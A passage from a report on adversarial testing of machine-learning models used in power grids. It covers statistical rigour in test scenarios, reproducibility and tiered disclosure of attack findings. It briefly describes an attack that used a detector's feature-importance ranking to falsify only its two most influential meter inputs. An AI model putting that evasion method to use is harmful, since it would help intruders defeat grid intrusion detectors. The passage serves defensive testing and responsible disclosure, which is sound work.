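A company should fix the number of test scenarios in advance. If it keeps adding scenarios until the result passes, it will eventually approve some systems that passed by luck. Chance can also make a system look worse than it is when a search program picks the most damaging of many attacks, because some attacks did well only by chance in the scenarios used for the search. The testers should run the chosen attack again on new scenarios and report that result.

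Each upper limit in the table also has a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the nine is too low could be as high as 45 percent. A claim about the whole table should use a stricter confidence level for each test, about 99.4 percent here.

These calculations account only for chance variation in which scenarios were sampled. They do not account for the possibility that a stronger attack exists or that the simulator is wrong, as it was about the repeated value from the real gateway. A report should describe these other uncertainties in words beside the figures. For example, it could include that the testers searched for 200 hours, that the reviewer's own attacks did no more harm than theirs, and that only 40 runs used real equipment.

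Vassilev and colleagues note that results in this field often cannot be compared because researchers use different assumptions and methods. A report should therefore include the practical details others need to repeat the tests. When Sánchez Collado tried to rerun published attacks on grid models, missing files and unspecified software versions caused several of the failures.

### Sharing results without handing over an attack

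A detailed test report is valuable to an intruder. In NERC's survey, the theft of sensitive information about the grid ranked 19th, just below attacks on AI tools. But if a utility keeps everything secret, others may go on using the same faulty product. One solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail:

| Reader | What to share |
|---|---|
| The public | The type of model, the threat model in general terms, attack budgets, number of tests, results, untested combinations and the date |
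| Regulators and other users of the product, in confidence | Which combinations caused failures, how to recognise them and how to repair the system |
| The vendor, the independent reviewer and the utility's own testers | Attack programs, altered readings, meter locations and the models themselves |

The last row should include some details that look harmless, such as the ranking of a model's most influential inputs that developers often publish to make its decisions easier to understand. Sánchez Collado describes an attack that used this kind of analysis to find an intrusion detector's two most important inputs and then altered only those. If a model is in use, an intruder could use its ranking to work out which meters to falsify first.

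A system that has passed tests against an attacker who knows the model also loses less if part of the report leaks.

Security researchers commonly give a vendor a fixed period to repair a fault before they publish it. On a grid, the repair may require new equipment at hundreds of substations, so a deadline that works for office software could lead to publication before the fault is repaired. Without a deadline, though, the vendor has little reason to hurry. A regulator could set the date case by case and warn other users immediately, so they can turn off retraining or return to manual switching in the meantime.

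Researchers outside the utility still need a version of the attack they can test. The testers can reproduce the failure on a standard grid with invented data and publish that version, which would not contain a real network's wiring or meter locations. A skilled intruder could adapt the method, so the testers should publish it only after the affected utilities have made their repairs.
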